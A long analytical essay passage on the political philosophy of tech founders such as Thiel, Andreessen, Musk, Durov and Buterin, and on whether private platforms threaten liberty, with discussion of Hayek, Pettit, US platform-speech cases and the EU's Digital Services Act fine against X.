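Thiel's fear of a world government is thoroughly libertarian, because nobody could escape one, but much else in his later thinking is not. In the Nixon Seminar's *Big Tech & China* (2021), he recalled criticising Google for refusing to work on AI with the American military while it worked with Chinese universities. A strict libertarian would say that a company may turn down any customer, including the Pentagon. In remarks quoted by an article in the Cato Institute's press archive, he also rejected the libertarian description of the National Security Agency as "big brother". He thought the agency collected everything because it had no idea what it was doing. *Reason* reports that he criticised free-trade ideology mainly because he thinks it stops the United States from being tough on China.

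At Aspen he went further, defending a strong American presidency as a cure for the "tyrannical" rule of lawyers. He said America's founders had designed the office to be more powerful than George III. He described the European Union as "the rule of law" and as a "bad AI", a bureaucratic system that reduces citizens to background characters in a video game. His criticism of the rule of law conflicts with Hayek's view that general rules known in advance make people free. A libertarian can object that Europe has too many laws, but the usual libertarian remedy is fewer and clearer laws, and it is hard to see how a stronger presidency would produce them.

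A libertarian writing in Daily Friend (2026), a South African news site, asked how Peter Thiel, who once seemed "one of us", came to build "the tools of state coercion". The reference was to Palantir, the data-analysis company Thiel co-founded, which sells software to armies, police forces and spy agencies. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Fukuyama, Thiel, and the Revenge of the Last Man*, Thiel believes that technology's growing influence on politics promotes liberty because it helps to break up entrenched "power centers". Some technology does promote liberty, such as encrypted messaging, which makes it harder for a government to watch its citizens. But software that helps a government to combine what it already knows about them has the opposite effect.

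Critics often explain Thiel's politics by his connection with Curtis Yarvin, a programmer who began blogging as Mencius Moldbug in 2007. Yarvin wants to replace democracy with a government run like a company, with an all-powerful chief executive whom the owners could dismiss. Residents could not vote but would be free to leave. He borrowed much from Hoppe, but unlike Hoppe he recommends something like monarchy.

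Thiel's venture firm invested in Yarvin's software company. In 2023, Thiel told Barton Gellman of *The Atlantic* that Yarvin was an "interesting and powerful" historian. But he thought Yarvin's proposed system would not work and would end up looking like Xi's China or Putin's Russia. He expected it to be bad for civil liberties and probably for technology. His objection is close to the case against the liberal dictator, and it counts against reading him as Yarvin's disciple.

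### Andreessen and Bezos on free markets

Marc Andreessen co-founded Netscape, which made an early web browser, and now runs the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. His *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023 says almost nothing about elections but a great deal about who should not interfere with technology. Its list of enemies includes central planning, bureaucracy, "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and the precautionary principle, the idea that new technology should wait until someone has shown it to be safe.

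The manifesto is less libertarian than its tone suggests. Andreessen rejects a universal basic income, but he sees no conflict between profits and a welfare system that protects the vulnerable, because markets create the wealth that pays for it. He also wants "liberal democracies" to be strong, including militarily. In philosophers' terms, these views make him a classical liberal.

One of Andreessen's complaints is that credentialed experts are unelected and unaccountable. A democrat could agree but add that venture capitalists are unelected too. Andreessen's best answer is that investors lose their own money when they are wrong, while an official who blocks a useful drug loses nothing. But the risk of losing money does little to protect people who were never customers of the companies these investors fund.

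His most extreme claim is that slowing down AI costs lives, and that allowing those deaths is a form of murder. If so, a majority has no more right to delay AI through regulation than to vote for the kidney lottery. A libertarian might defend the claim by saying that a ban is worse than failing to rescue people, because it stops someone else from rescuing them. But this defense assumes that the AI is safe. If it might also kill people, its makers are imposing a risk on others who haven't agreed to it, and somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

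Critics have focused on the manifesto's "patron saints", who include Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, an Italian Futurist who glorified war and later supported Mussolini. The manifesto also paraphrases his line that beauty exists only in struggle. Marinetti is a disturbing choice for Andreessen, who says he opposes authoritarianism. But the choice is weak evidence of fascism, because the same list includes Adam Smith and Brad DeLong, an economist who served in the Clinton administration and co-wrote the study showing that European cities grew faster without absolute princes. James Burnham is a more relevant name on the list. He argued in the 1940s that a minority rules every society, including democracies, and that liberty survives only while rival elites keep each other in check. The *New York Times* reported in January 2025 that Andreessen had also cited Yarvin approvingly.

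Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, has said much less about democracy. In February 2025 he told the staff of the *Washington Post*, which he owns, that its opinion pages would defend "personal liberties and free markets" every day, and that other outlets could publish opposing views. He argued, much as Hayek did, that freedom is ethical because it "minimizes coercion" and practical because it drives invention.

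Bezos does not reject democracy in the note. In 2016 he had used the phrase "democracy dies in darkness" to explain why institutions such as newspapers matter, and the *Post* adopted it as a slogan the next year. In April 2021 he supported a rise in the American corporate tax rate, which few libertarians would do. Libertarians would defend his decision about the opinion pages because they think the owner of a newspaper may print what he likes, while a democrat can accept that as law and still regret that a paper serving the capital will no longer carry one side of the argument about markets.

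### Musk and Durov on speech

Elon Musk's best-known view about speech is a democratic one. In April 2022, the day after Twitter accepted his offer to buy it, he wrote that by free speech he meant "that which matches the law". He argued that if people wanted less free speech, they would ask their government to pass laws to that effect, so a platform that restricted more speech than the law did was acting against the will of the people.

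The argument is democratic in form, because it gives the final decision to voters instead of the platform's owner. It also departs from libertarianism, which lets owners set their own rules whatever the voters want. But laws about speech don't always reflect what voters want. In the United States the First Amendment stops Congress from banning most offensive speech, however large a majority might favour a ban, so the fact that a racial slur is legal doesn't show that Americans want to see it on every website.

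Elsewhere the principle means obeying governments that restrict speech. Shortly before Turkey's elections in May 2023, Twitter limited access to some posts there. Musk told a critic that Turkey would otherwise have slowed down the whole service. Limiting the posts may have been better for Turkish users, but doing so just before they voted was no victory for the will of the people. In Brazil in 2024, Musk instead defied a judge who had ordered the platform, by then called X, to block certain accounts. He said the orders broke Brazilian law. The court suspended X for more than a month until it complied.

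Musk hasn't always applied the rule at home either. In December 2022 Twitter suspended several journalists who had reported on an account that legally tracked his private jet using public flight data. He then asked users to vote on when to restore them, and followed the result. A month earlier he had restored Donald Trump's account after users voted for it by 51.8 per cent to 48.2. These polls fell well short of majority rule, since Musk chose the questions and decided which results to follow.

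At a conference in 2016, Musk suggested that settlers on Mars should vote on laws directly. Passing a law would take 60 per cent of the vote, but just over 40 per cent could repeal it, and every law would expire unless people renewed it. Buchanan and Tullock would recognise the higher threshold for passing laws. Unlike most supermajority rules, Musk's doesn't protect old laws, because a law lasts only as long as it could pass again. His system favours having no law at all, which suits a libertarian but would worry anyone who depends on a law for protection, such as a tenant with nowhere else to live.

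Musk has often sided with regulators on AI. In August 2024 he said California should probably pass a bill that would have required the makers of the largest models to take safety measures. According to Tuddenham, Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI also backed Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, when he called in September 2026 for the industry to slow the rate at which models gain new abilities. Supporting a voluntary slowdown is different from accepting a law, but all three men's positions differ greatly from Thiel's.

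Pavel Durov has more personal experience of state control than the other founders discussed here. He founded VKontakte, Russia's largest social network, and by his account lost it after he refused to give the security services data about Ukrainian protesters. He left Russia in 2014 and built up the messaging service Telegram from abroad. That year he told the *New York Times* that he was "not a big fan of the idea of countries".

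French police arrested Durov in August 2024, and prosecutors charged him with complicity in crimes committed by Telegram's users and with refusing to help investigators. Durov replied that a country with a complaint should take action against the service, not its chief executive. He added that Telegram is ready to leave a country if it can't agree with the regulator on the balance between privacy and security. This is Hirschman's exit, except that the company leaves, and users lose the service even if they are happy with their country's laws. Telegram soon changed its terms so that it could give the authorities the phone numbers and internet addresses of suspected criminals in response to valid legal requests.

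Durov's complaints now concern democracies as much as Russia. In October 2025 he warned that time was running out to save the free internet, citing Britain's plans for digital identity, Australia's age checks and a European proposal to scan private messages, all of which elected governments were behind. In May 2025 he said that French intelligence had asked him to silence conservative voices before an election in Romania, which the French authorities denied. Unlike Thiel, he argued that fair elections and free speech depend on each other. On that view, a law against private messaging harms democracy even if a majority votes for it, as a vote to close a newspaper would. The argument would be stronger if Telegram encrypted ordinary chats so that the company couldn't read them, but it does that only for chats that users mark as secret.

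### Buterin's better votes

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain network Ethereum, shares the others' distrust of concentrated power but applies it more evenly, counting both companies and governments among the dangers. In November 2023 he answered Andreessen's manifesto with an essay, *My techno-optimism*. He agreed that technology has done enormous good, but argued that its direction matters as well as its speed. He wants people to build technology that helps them defend themselves and each other without putting anyone in charge.

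He also thinks that voting needs better tools, and has promoted quadratic voting, which the economist Glen Weyl helped to develop. Everyone gets the same budget of credits to spend across many issues, and the cost of voting on an issue is the square of the number of votes cast. One vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and ten cost 100. People can buy more votes on the issues they care most about, but each extra vote costs more than the last.

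Quadratic voting helps where majority rule ignores how much people have at stake, as when two neighbours outvote a trumpet player who would lose ten times as much as either of them would gain. With quadratic voting, each neighbour might spend 1 credit on one vote. The trumpet player can then outvote them both by spending 9 credits on three votes, which leaves her fewer credits for questions that matter less to her. In 2019 Democrats in the Colorado House of Representatives used the method to prioritise spending bills, giving each member 100 credits.

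Buterin has written about a serious weakness in quadratic voting. Someone with 100 credits can buy ten votes on a single issue, but if he spreads the same credits over 100 fake accounts, he can buy 100 votes, one for each account. Friends can get much the same advantage by agreeing to vote on each other's issues. The system therefore needs a reliable check that each voter is a single real person, and a secret ballot so that nobody can prove how they voted and collect a favour for it. Governments are quite good at providing both, which weakens the case for doing without them.

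Buterin has made the same kind of criticism of his own industry. Many cryptocurrency projects give each coin one vote, and in August 2021 he argued that this lets the richest holders dominate and makes it easy to buy votes. A libertarian might see nothing wrong with that, since the coins are the holders' property. Buterin has also worked on ways to use a common fund to match small donations to public goods, so that a project with many small supporters gets more than a project with a single rich backer. If taxes pay for the fund, this goes beyond a minimal state. He may be the best example of a founder who holds both libertarian and democratic commitments, since his proposals reflect distrust of the state but not of voters.

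### Whether a few founders speak for an industry

Gil Durán's book *The Nerd Reich* (2026) treats Thiel, Andreessen, Srinivasan, Yarvin and their allies as a single movement whose members want people like themselves to rule. Jacobin reads Thiel similarly, interpreting his investments as a sign that he sees public accountability as a weakness to overcome.

Durán has real connections to point to. Thiel funded Friedman's Seasteading Institute and Yarvin's company, and he and Andreessen backed Friedman's fund for charter cities. But investors back many projects, and Thiel has said that Yarvin's plan would lead to tyranny. The people on the list also disagree about what should come next, which makes it less likely that they form a movement with a common goal. Brockmann and colleagues offer a less dramatic reading, in which most of the tech elite believe in democracy but do not see how their own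 wealth distorts it.

Durán's critics reply that a few outspoken founders are being taken to represent thousands of others. The 2017 survey supports them, since a large majority of founders supported Clinton and wanted the rich to pay more tax. Journalists and academics also have reasons to pick the most striking texts, because founders who accept elections and want a shorter building code don't get books written about them.

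The reply is limited because some founders have much more power than others. If 99 owners of small software companies support democracy and the hundredth founder owns a social network with hundreds of millions of users, their average opinion is a poor guide to what will happen on the network. So Durán could be wrong about the industry as a whole and still have reason to worry about a few founders.

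Outspoken founders and quieter ones were closer on regulation than either side in this dispute tends to admit. The typical founder in 2017 would have disagreed with Thiel about Trump, taxes and the welfare state, but was at least as hostile to regulating business as the average Republican voter.

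## Whether private platforms can threaten liberty

A founder who controls a large social network decides what hundreds of millions of people see there, but he has no power to tax or imprison them. Many libertarians conclude that a platform can treat its users badly but cannot take away their freedom. They argue that the owner is using his own property, as a pub owner does when he decides whom to serve. In their view, users accepted his terms when they signed up and are free to leave if they dislike them.

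Murray Rothbard gives the strictest version of this view in *F.A. Hayek and the Concept of Coercion*, a chapter that appears online in Mises Daily. He limits coercion to physical violence, or the threat of it, against a person or their just property. By that definition, what people call "economic power" is only the right to refuse an exchange, which everyone has. Suppose A won't deal with B, and B draws a gun to make him. Rothbard argues that either A's refusal was coercion and B is defending himself, or it wasn't and B is the aggressor, with no position in between.

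Terms of service usually let the owner change them later, so users who accept them also agree to whatever the owner decides next. This weakens the argument that users have consented to a platform's rules, and makes their consent depend largely on whether they can leave.

### The only spring in an oasis

Hayek thought people could coerce each other without violence, but only in unusual cases. A famous artist who will paint my portrait only for an enormous fee isn't coercing me, because I can do without the portrait. But suppose people settled at an oasis on the assumption that water would always be available at a reasonable price. If a second spring dries up, they have to do whatever the owner of the remaining one demands, and Hayek calls that a clear case of coercion. He would probably require such a monopolist to charge everyone the same price.

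Hamowy (1981), in *Hayek's Concept of Freedom*, a reprint of a 1961 review, asked at what price selling water from the settlers' only spring becomes coercive. Without competitors, there is no competitive price for comparison. If the owner thinks the spring is sacred and refuses to sell at all, the settlers die of thirst, yet he doesn't coerce anyone in Hayek's sense because he makes nobody do anything.

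Hayek's reply, *Freedom and Coercion* (1981), added that coercion must leave people worse off than if the coercer had not acted. He held that the oasis case still counts as coercion because people are entitled to rely on such a service. He said the same of the only doctor who can perform an urgent operation, and wanted the law to require the doctor to help, for the normal fee if the patient can pay it. He admitted that the exact distinction "may be difficult to state".

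Rothbard thought such a duty would enslave the doctor. He also pointed out that the owner of the spring had not poisoned the other springs. Hayek's argument is stronger, because a duty to serve people at a normal price is far from slavery. English common law long required innkeepers to take in travellers if they had room. But Hamowy's question about where to draw the line is a good one, and it matters for platforms.

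Few people need a social network to survive, so on a literal reading none is comparable to Hayek's oasis, where settlers depend on one owner's spring for water. But his test also covers services that are crucial to preserving "what I most value", which might include a livelihood. A trader who makes all her sales through one online marketplace is more like the worker in another of his examples, a mining town where the manager can tyrannise anyone he dislikes. Like the settlers, she relied on the old terms continuing when she built her business.

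App stores come closer still. In October 2019 Apple removed HKmap.live, an app that showed where the police were during the Hong Kong protests, a day after a Chinese state newspaper criticised the company for carrying it. iPhone owners could no longer get the app from the only store Apple allowed, but they could still use its website.

### Power that nobody has used

Under Hayek's definition, an owner who demands nothing from his users does not coerce them. Pettit describes a kindly master who also demands nothing from his slave, though the slave is still a slave. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, gives a more ordinary example. An employer could fire staff for speaking for or against the government but lets them say what they like at election time, so they can speak only because the employer permits it.

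Pettit counts it as interference to remove an option, attach a penalty to it or misrepresent it. A network that deletes a post removes an option. If it hides the post while the author believes that followers can see it, it misrepresents an option. Il Sole 24 Ore's column *Mind the Economy / Justice 143* concludes that people who make a living from online content, even those whom the algorithm rewards, are not free if everything depends on a power that owes nobody an explanation.

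Critics object that this view makes everyone unfree, since any large enough group of neighbours could gang up on one person. Pettit answers that protection need only be adequate, not complete, and need only cover basic liberties such as communicating and associating. He proposes an "eyeball test", which people pass if they can look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Someone who might lose an account with forty followers passes easily. A journalist who depends on a network for her income, and tones down an article about its owner, fails because she has good reason for deference.

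This is not an argument against markets as such. Pettit (2006), in *Freedom in the market*, rejects both the slogan that property is theft and the slogan that taxation is theft. The philosopher John Thrasher, in a book review for the Independent Institute, doubts that it helps to treat freedom as a status. He argues that the idea mattered when some people were slaves, but that in a liberal society all adult citizens have the same status, and how free they are depends on their rights and whether they can use them. Users of a platform do have the same status as each other, but his argument is less convincing about users and the platform's owner, because only the owner can change the rules.

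### Firms as private governments

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson makes a related complaint about employers in *When the Market Was “Left”* and a companion lecture. She describes the typical American workplace, at first without naming it, as a government that she calls a communist dictatorship. Its subjects cannot elect or remove their superiors. It owns all the means of production, may read people's emails, and punishes disobedience mainly with exile, which means losing your job.

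Anderson defines a private government as one that can give people orders in some part of their lives and punish them for disobeying, and that treats its reasons as none of their business. A dictatorship is therefore a private government even though it is a state, while a club that answers to its members is not one, at least for them.

She argues that early champions of free markets, such as Thomas Paine, expected markets to free people from masters because most would work for themselves. The Industrial Revolution instead put most people under new masters, but people kept using the old arguments. A woman who sells pottery or makes videos on a platform has no boss and owns her tools, as Paine hoped, yet one company may be able to cut her off from most of her customers.

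Only part of Anderson's definition fits a social network well. Users rarely have any standing to question its decisions, but it gives them few orders and can punish them only by restricting or closing their accounts, whereas an employer controls much of a person's day. The economist Tyler Cowen, who commented on the lectures, thought her "communist dictators" line might be "deliberately hyperbolic" even about employers (*My Tanner lecture comment on Elizabeth Anderson*, Marginal Revolution, 2015).

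Defenders of markets reply that competition disperses power better than politics does. Hayek argued that someone with almost no property can be free as long as no single owner controls everything that person needs. He quoted Trotsky's remark that where the state is the only employer, opposition means "death by slow starvation". A person can use five social networks at once but usually lives under one national government. If a majority takes control of speech there, the minority has nowhere else to post. Even Anderson allows that workers have many dictatorships to choose from. This reply is powerful as long as people have good alternatives.

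### What it costs to leave

A service has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. Suppose a user has 100 contacts on a social network, and that reaching each one is worth 1 to her. A rival service has better features, worth an extra 20, but none of her contacts use it. If she switched alone, she would be worse off by 80.

| | Stay | Move alone | Move with all contacts |
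|---|---|---|---|
| The services are separate | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| They exchange all messages | 100 | 120 | 120 |
| They exchange messages worth 70 per cent of her contacts' value | 100 | 90 | 120 |

If the services are separate, she loses 80 by moving alone, although she and her contacts would each gain 20 by moving together. She should wait until more than 40 of them have moved, because with 41 on the rival, the rival is worth 61 to her and the old network is worth 59. But if everyone waits for 41 others, nobody moves. The old network's owner can also make the service almost 80 worse for her before she would leave alone, just as a town can overcharge residents by as much as moving would cost them.

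If the services must exchange messages, she gains 20 by moving alone, without having to persuade anyone else to move. Email already works like this, since people can change provider and still write to everyone they know. But a poor connection may not be enough, because in this example moving alone is worthwhile only if the connection preserves more than 80 per cent of the value of her contacts.

The example exaggerates how trapped people are, because they can use both services while they wait. In the early twentieth century, many American businesses had two telephones because rival companies' lines didn't connect. Some contacts also matter more than others. Suppose each of eleven close friends values each of the other ten at 9, and all other contacts at 10 in total. If the friends move together, each keeps 90, loses 10 and gains 20, and so comes out ahead by 10 even if nobody else follows.

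This helps explain how dominant networks have lost their users. News Corporation bought MySpace's parent company for $580 million in 2005 and sold MySpace for about $35 million in 2011, after much of its audience had left for Facebook. Facebook had begun by signing up one university at a time, so new users found their friends already there. Google's Orkut was once the leading social network in Brazil, but Facebook overtook it, and Google closed it in 2014.

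Facebook has proved harder to displace, partly because it bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. TikTok grew anyway by showing people videos from strangers, so it mattered much less whether their friends had joined. In November 2025 an American judge cited competition from TikTok and YouTube in ruling that Meta, Facebook's parent company, did not have a monopoly.

Twitter's users had an easier way out in July 2023, when Meta launched a rival service, Threads, and let people sign up with their Instagram accounts and bring the list of people they followed. About 100 million joined within five days. Many who disliked Musk's rules moved to a service that Mark Zuckerberg controls. Competition let them choose between owners but gave them no say in how either owner ran his service. It can also take ten years for users to leave a network, which is too late to help a candidate whom the network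 silences a month before an election.

### A feed before an election

On the day of the US congressional elections in November 2010, Facebook showed about 60 million users a reminder to vote, with pictures of friends who said they had voted. Researchers working with the company compared these users with others who saw no message or a plainer one, and estimated that the experiment produced about 340,000 extra votes. The reminder favoured no party, but Facebook could have shown it only in places where most voters supported the same party.

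Elon Musk endorsed Donald Trump on 13 July 2024. Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic found that views of Musk's posts on X then rose by about 138 per cent and reposts by 238 per cent, and suggested that X might have changed its algorithm. They couldn't inspect the algorithm, though. A gunman had also tried to kill Trump that day, which would have increased interest in the subject anyway.

Rothbard would see no threat to liberty even if Musk had ordered the change, since newspaper owners also campaign for candidates. The change also passes Hayek's test, because the feed doesn't force anyone to vote a particular way. But newspaper readers all see the same front page and can judge its slant, while each user of X sees a different feed.

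Pettit holds that manipulating how people perceive their options can be interference, and that people can be dominated without knowing it. He would not need to establish what X did in July 2024, because an unchecked power to manipulate users is enough for domination. His theory can help decide what safeguards a network needs, but it can't show whether a feed changed an election. In a large experiment around the 2020 election, researchers gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months and found no significant change in their political attitudes. A feed may have less power over opinion than its critics fear, though a small effect on turnout could still decide a close race.

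### A ban on a politician

Twitter banned Trump on 8 January 2021, two days after his supporters stormed the Capitol, because it thought his posts might encourage more violence. He was still president and had about 88 million followers. Libertarians could defend Twitter's right to refuse him, and as head of state he still had power without the account. He later started his own network, Truth Social, and both X (formerly Twitter) and Facebook had let him back before he won the 2024 election.

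A local councillor banned from Twitter couldn't have started a network, as Trump did. After Trump's ban, many of his supporters turned to Parler, a smaller rival, but within days Apple and Google removed it from their app stores and Amazon stopped hosting it. Parler was offline for about a month. Jack Dorsey, who ran Twitter, defended the ban but called the precedent dangerous. He said the check on a company like his had been that people could go elsewhere, and that the action against Parler had put this in doubt. Together, several companies had come closer to leaving people with no alternative than Twitter could alone.

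A republican would also ask whether the ban followed known rules and whether anyone independent could review it. Facebook had suspended Trump indefinitely. In May 2021 its Oversight Board, a panel of outsiders funded by the company, upheld the suspension but objected that Facebook's rules did not provide for indefinite suspensions. Facebook then set a term of two years. The board did check Facebook's power in this case, but it existed because Facebook had chosen to create it.

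### A founder whom shareholders cannot outvote

Meta's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) puts Zuckerberg's share of the votes at 60.8 per cent on 1 April 2026. He owns only about 13.5 per cent of the shares, but nearly all of his carry ten votes each, while ordinary shares carry one. At Alphabet, which owns Google and YouTube, Larry Page and Sergey Brin together control 52.7 per cent of the votes.

Musk's control of X is tighter. X became part of his AI company, xAI, which his rocket company, SpaceX, bought in February 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reports that he held 85.1 per cent of SpaceX's votes before it offered shares to the public. The June prospectus put his share of the votes after the offering at more than 82 per cent, according to JBizNews' *Going Public, Staying in Command* (2026). SpaceX's amended prospectus, the *S-1/A*, states that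 his shares let him choose the entire board.

In May 2026 Meta's shareholders voted on a proposal about this two-class structure. Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) records 1.31 billion votes for it and 3.65 billion against. The newsletter *Meta AGM Results* calculated that support rises from 26.5 to 85.2 per cent when Zuckerberg's votes are excluded, assuming he cast them all against.

Investors have little to complain about on libertarian grounds, because they knew the terms when they bought their shares and can sell them. Users are in a different position, and it isn't clear that giving investors more power would help them. Excluding Zuckerberg's votes, only 13.6 per cent of votes supported a report on human rights, and 11.1 per cent supported linking executives' pay to child safety. Ending his control would make him answer to investors, who mostly voted against both proposals.

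It would still remove one person's power to overrule everyone else. This matters particularly to the philosopher Niko Kolodny, whose views Pettit discusses. Kolodny objects to people being set beneath other people, and thinks it a category mistake to call someone inferior to a collective body such as a company. On his view, users might have a complaint against Zuckerberg that they wouldn't have against a company with thousands of small owners. But this holds only if they have a genuine relationship with him, which is doubtful for people he will never meet.

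From 2009 Facebook let its users reject policy changes by vote, but the result bound the company only if 30 per cent of active users took part. In November 2012 it proposed abolishing these votes, along with other changes, and put the proposal to its users the next month. About 88 per cent of those who voted were against, but fewer than 700,000 people voted and the threshold was about 300 million, so Facebook went ahead.

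## Arguments for and against regulating platforms by democratic law

Facebook's users lost their votes on its policies in 2012, but most of them can still vote for legislators, who can pass laws that bind Facebook. In the 2020s, American states, the European Union and Australia have passed laws about what platforms may delete, what they must disclose, which rivals they must connect to and how old their users must be. Libertarians oppose most of these laws, though not always for the same reasons, but some support a few of them.

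### Laws against removing opinions

In 2021 Texas and Florida passed laws against political bias in moderation. According to FIRE's *Moody v. NetChoice*, a case summary by an American free-speech group, both states were responding to a perception that large platforms used their rules against conservatives. Texas's law, HB 20, covers networks with more than 50 million monthly users in the United States. It forbids them to remove, hide or demote a post because of the opinion it expresses. Florida's SB 7072 forbids large platforms to ban candidates for office, with fines of $250,000 a day if the candidate is running statewide. Supporters can defend such laws as follows:

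1. Much political argument now takes place on a few large networks.
2. Their owners can silence an opinion there, and users can't easily take their audience elsewhere.
3. Carrying a stranger's post doesn't commit the owner to it, since nobody thinks Facebook agrees with all its users.
4. When people depend on a business, a legislature may make it serve everyone on equal terms, as telephone companies must.
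5. So a legislature may forbid these owners to exclude opinions.

This is mainly an argument from non-domination. The objection is to the power itself, so it does not depend on how biased the platforms were in 2021.

Platform owners reject the comparison with telephones because a social network ranks and removes posts under its own standards, while a phone company doesn't decide which calls you hear first. Editors of newspapers and anthologies also speak by choosing other people's words. In 1974 the US Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised, and platform owners claim the same protection. Their argument rests on negative liberty, since the interference they fear comes from the state.

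The majority in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) largely agreed with the owners. It held that a state may not interfere with the editing of a feed "simply because it would prefer a different mix of messages". Davis Wright Tremaine's *SCOTUS Moody Ruling a Win for Online Platforms* (2024), a law firm's summary, notes that the majority said the appeals court that had sided with Texas "was wrong". But the justices did not strike down either law. As the Congressional Research Service explains, they sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws cover, such as direct messages, which may involve no editing.

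Techdirt's *Judge Says Florida’s Social Media Law Is “Literally Impossible” To Obey* (2026) reports that the Florida case is now going to trial. The state had argued that algorithms choose the posts without human involvement. Judge Robert Hinkle replied that people write the standards the algorithms apply. That is true of the six platforms in the case, but the Supreme Court left open the case of a feed that has no standards and only shows users more of what they have watched. The owner of such a feed would look much less like an editor.

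Strict libertarians can reject such regulation without appealing to the First Amendment, because they think the network is the owner's property. Goldman (2024), in the Cato Institute's review of Supreme Court cases, welcomed the majority opinion as "a rousing celebration of the First Amendment online". Libertarians who follow Hayek have more room to disagree, since he would have required the owner of the only spring to serve everyone at the same price. In 2021 the law professor Eugene Volokh, whose blog appears on *Reason*'s website, suggested that a legislature could perhaps require a platform to host lawful posts but leave it free to recommend what it likes.

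Volokh's distinction gives users their strongest case, because it leaves the owner's own choices alone. But it would help them less than they might hope, since few people see a post that the network never recommends. Texas's HB 20 goes much further. A network that removes posts encouraging teenagers to harm themselves would have to remove posts discouraging self-harm too, or carry both. The state's attorney general can sue under the law, so users would gain protection from the owner by giving an elected politician a say in what counts as an opinion.

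### Pressure from officials

Officials can also influence moderation without passing a law. In 2021 the White House and federal health officials repeatedly urged platforms to remove posts about Covid vaccines, and President Biden said the platforms were "killing people". Missouri, Louisiana and five users sued. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) the Supreme Court ruled six to three that they lacked standing, meaning they had not shown the kind of injury that entitles someone to sue. The platforms had started restricting such posts on their own, so it was hard to prove that officials had caused any particular deletion. The dissenters thought at least one user had proved it.

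The ruling did not settle when a request becomes a threat. The Court had said more about that a month earlier in a case about the National Rifle Association, holding unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing a group for its views. But a user who can't see what officials told a platform will rarely be able to prove coercion.

This kind of pressure is harder to defend than the Texas law. No legislature votes on it, so supporters of majority rule can't appeal to the majority's authority, and voters may never learn that it happened. Administrations of both parties have used it. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in August 2024 that Biden administration officials had pressed Facebook for months over Covid posts and that he regretted not speaking out more. In October 2025 Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration officers, after Trump's attorney general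 demanded it.

A complete ban on contact would go too far, because the police need to be able to tell a network about a terrorist's account. If officials had to publish their requests, with a delay when an investigation required one, they could still warn networks but would find it harder to threaten them.

### What the European Commission found against X

The European Union's Digital Services Act leaves owners freer than Texas law does to decide which lawful posts to delete, but regulates how they decide. A platform must give users its reasons and hear their complaints. Services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as threats to children or elections. The European Parliament approved the Act in July 2022 by 539 votes to 54.

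On 5 December 2025, the European Commission, the EU's executive, issued the first fine under the Act. It found that X had broken three of the Act's rules for at least 27 months and fined it €120 million in total (*Commission Decision*, 2025). Libertarians could disagree among themselves about each rule.

| Finding | Fine | A libertarian case for the rule | A libertarian case against it |
|---|---|---|---|
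| The "verified" tick misled users | €45 million | Fraud violates people's rights | X argued that users knew what the tick now meant |
| The public record of advertisements was incomplete and hard to search | €35 million | People can judge an advertisement better if they know who paid | Nobody owes strangers a record of private contracts |
| Researchers could not get data that was already public | €40 million | Nobody owns facts that anyone can see | The servers belong to X |

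The finding about the tick is the easiest for a libertarian to accept. Twitter had mostly given ticks to well-known people and organisations, but after Musk bought the company in 2022, anyone could get one for $8 a month (Chan, *Elon Musk's X fined $140 million by EU for breaching digital regulations*, 2025). The Act doesn't require platforms to verify anyone (UKE, the Polish regulator, *European Commission imposes first fine under the DSA*, 2025), just as a grocer doesn't have to sell organic apples but may not label other apples organic.

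American officials called the fine censorship. Vice President JD Vance said the Commission was punishing X for refusing to censor, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the fine an attack on the American people. Censorship is a poor description of this decision, since none of the three findings requires X to delete a post. The Commission's spokesman said the decision had "nothing to do with content moderation", according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk, Trump administration go scorched Earth on EU*.

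Critics have better evidence in a letter that Thierry Breton, then the commissioner in charge of the Act, sent to Musk in August 2024, hours before Musk interviewed Donald Trump on X. Breton reminded Musk of his legal duties and warned about harmful content spreading in Europe. The Commission said Breton had not cleared the letter with its president, but a letter from a regulator is hard to ignore. The duty to reduce risks to "civic discourse" makes such letters more worrying. No company can know in advance exactly what that duty requires, so Hayek's objection to vague rules fully applies.

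In December 2025 the United States government then barred Breton and four others from the country, including campaigners against online hate and disinformation. DW reported that Rubio accused them of leading efforts to coerce American platforms. Breton had held public power, but a campaigner who asks a platform to change its rules is exercising free speech.

### Whose majority may bind a global service

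Even a fair rule needs a legislature with the authority to make it. The Commission's case for that authority has a simple structure:

1. The people of a territory may decide, through elected representatives, how businesses must treat them there.
2. X offers its service to people in the EU.
3. The rules concern how X treats those people.
4. So the EU may apply the rules to X, wherever its owner lives.

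This argument relies on the political form of positive liberty. A strict libertarian would reject its opening premise for any legislature, including Congress. Most of X's defenders accept the premise but dispute how the Commission applied it.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026) objects that the Commission reached companies "not present or operating within its jurisdiction". X has an Irish company with an office in Dublin, but the Commission also imposed the fine on two American parent companies and on Musk himself, and it can collect the whole sum from any of them. It treated them as a single business under Musk's control, using a concept from competition law. The Justice Department replies that shareholders are not normally liable for a company's debts.

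The Commission's broad definition made little difference to this fine. The maximum is 6 per cent of worldwide turnover, and the Commission says the total was below that limit even counting only the turnover of X's own parent company. The definition could matter much more in a future case, because the limit would be far higher if the sales of all Musk's companies counted. Libertarians disagree about limited liability. Some defend it as a contract between a company and its creditors, while others say it is a privilege from the state when it limits liability towards people who never agreed to it.

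*The Foreign Censorship Threat Part II* (2026), by the House Judiciary Committee's Republican majority, is more concerned with Americans who use the platforms. It investigates whether foreign laws "compel, coerce, or influence" companies to censor speech in the United States. Because a company may find it cheaper to have one set of rules for the whole world, Americans could end up subject to rules that Europeans voted for.

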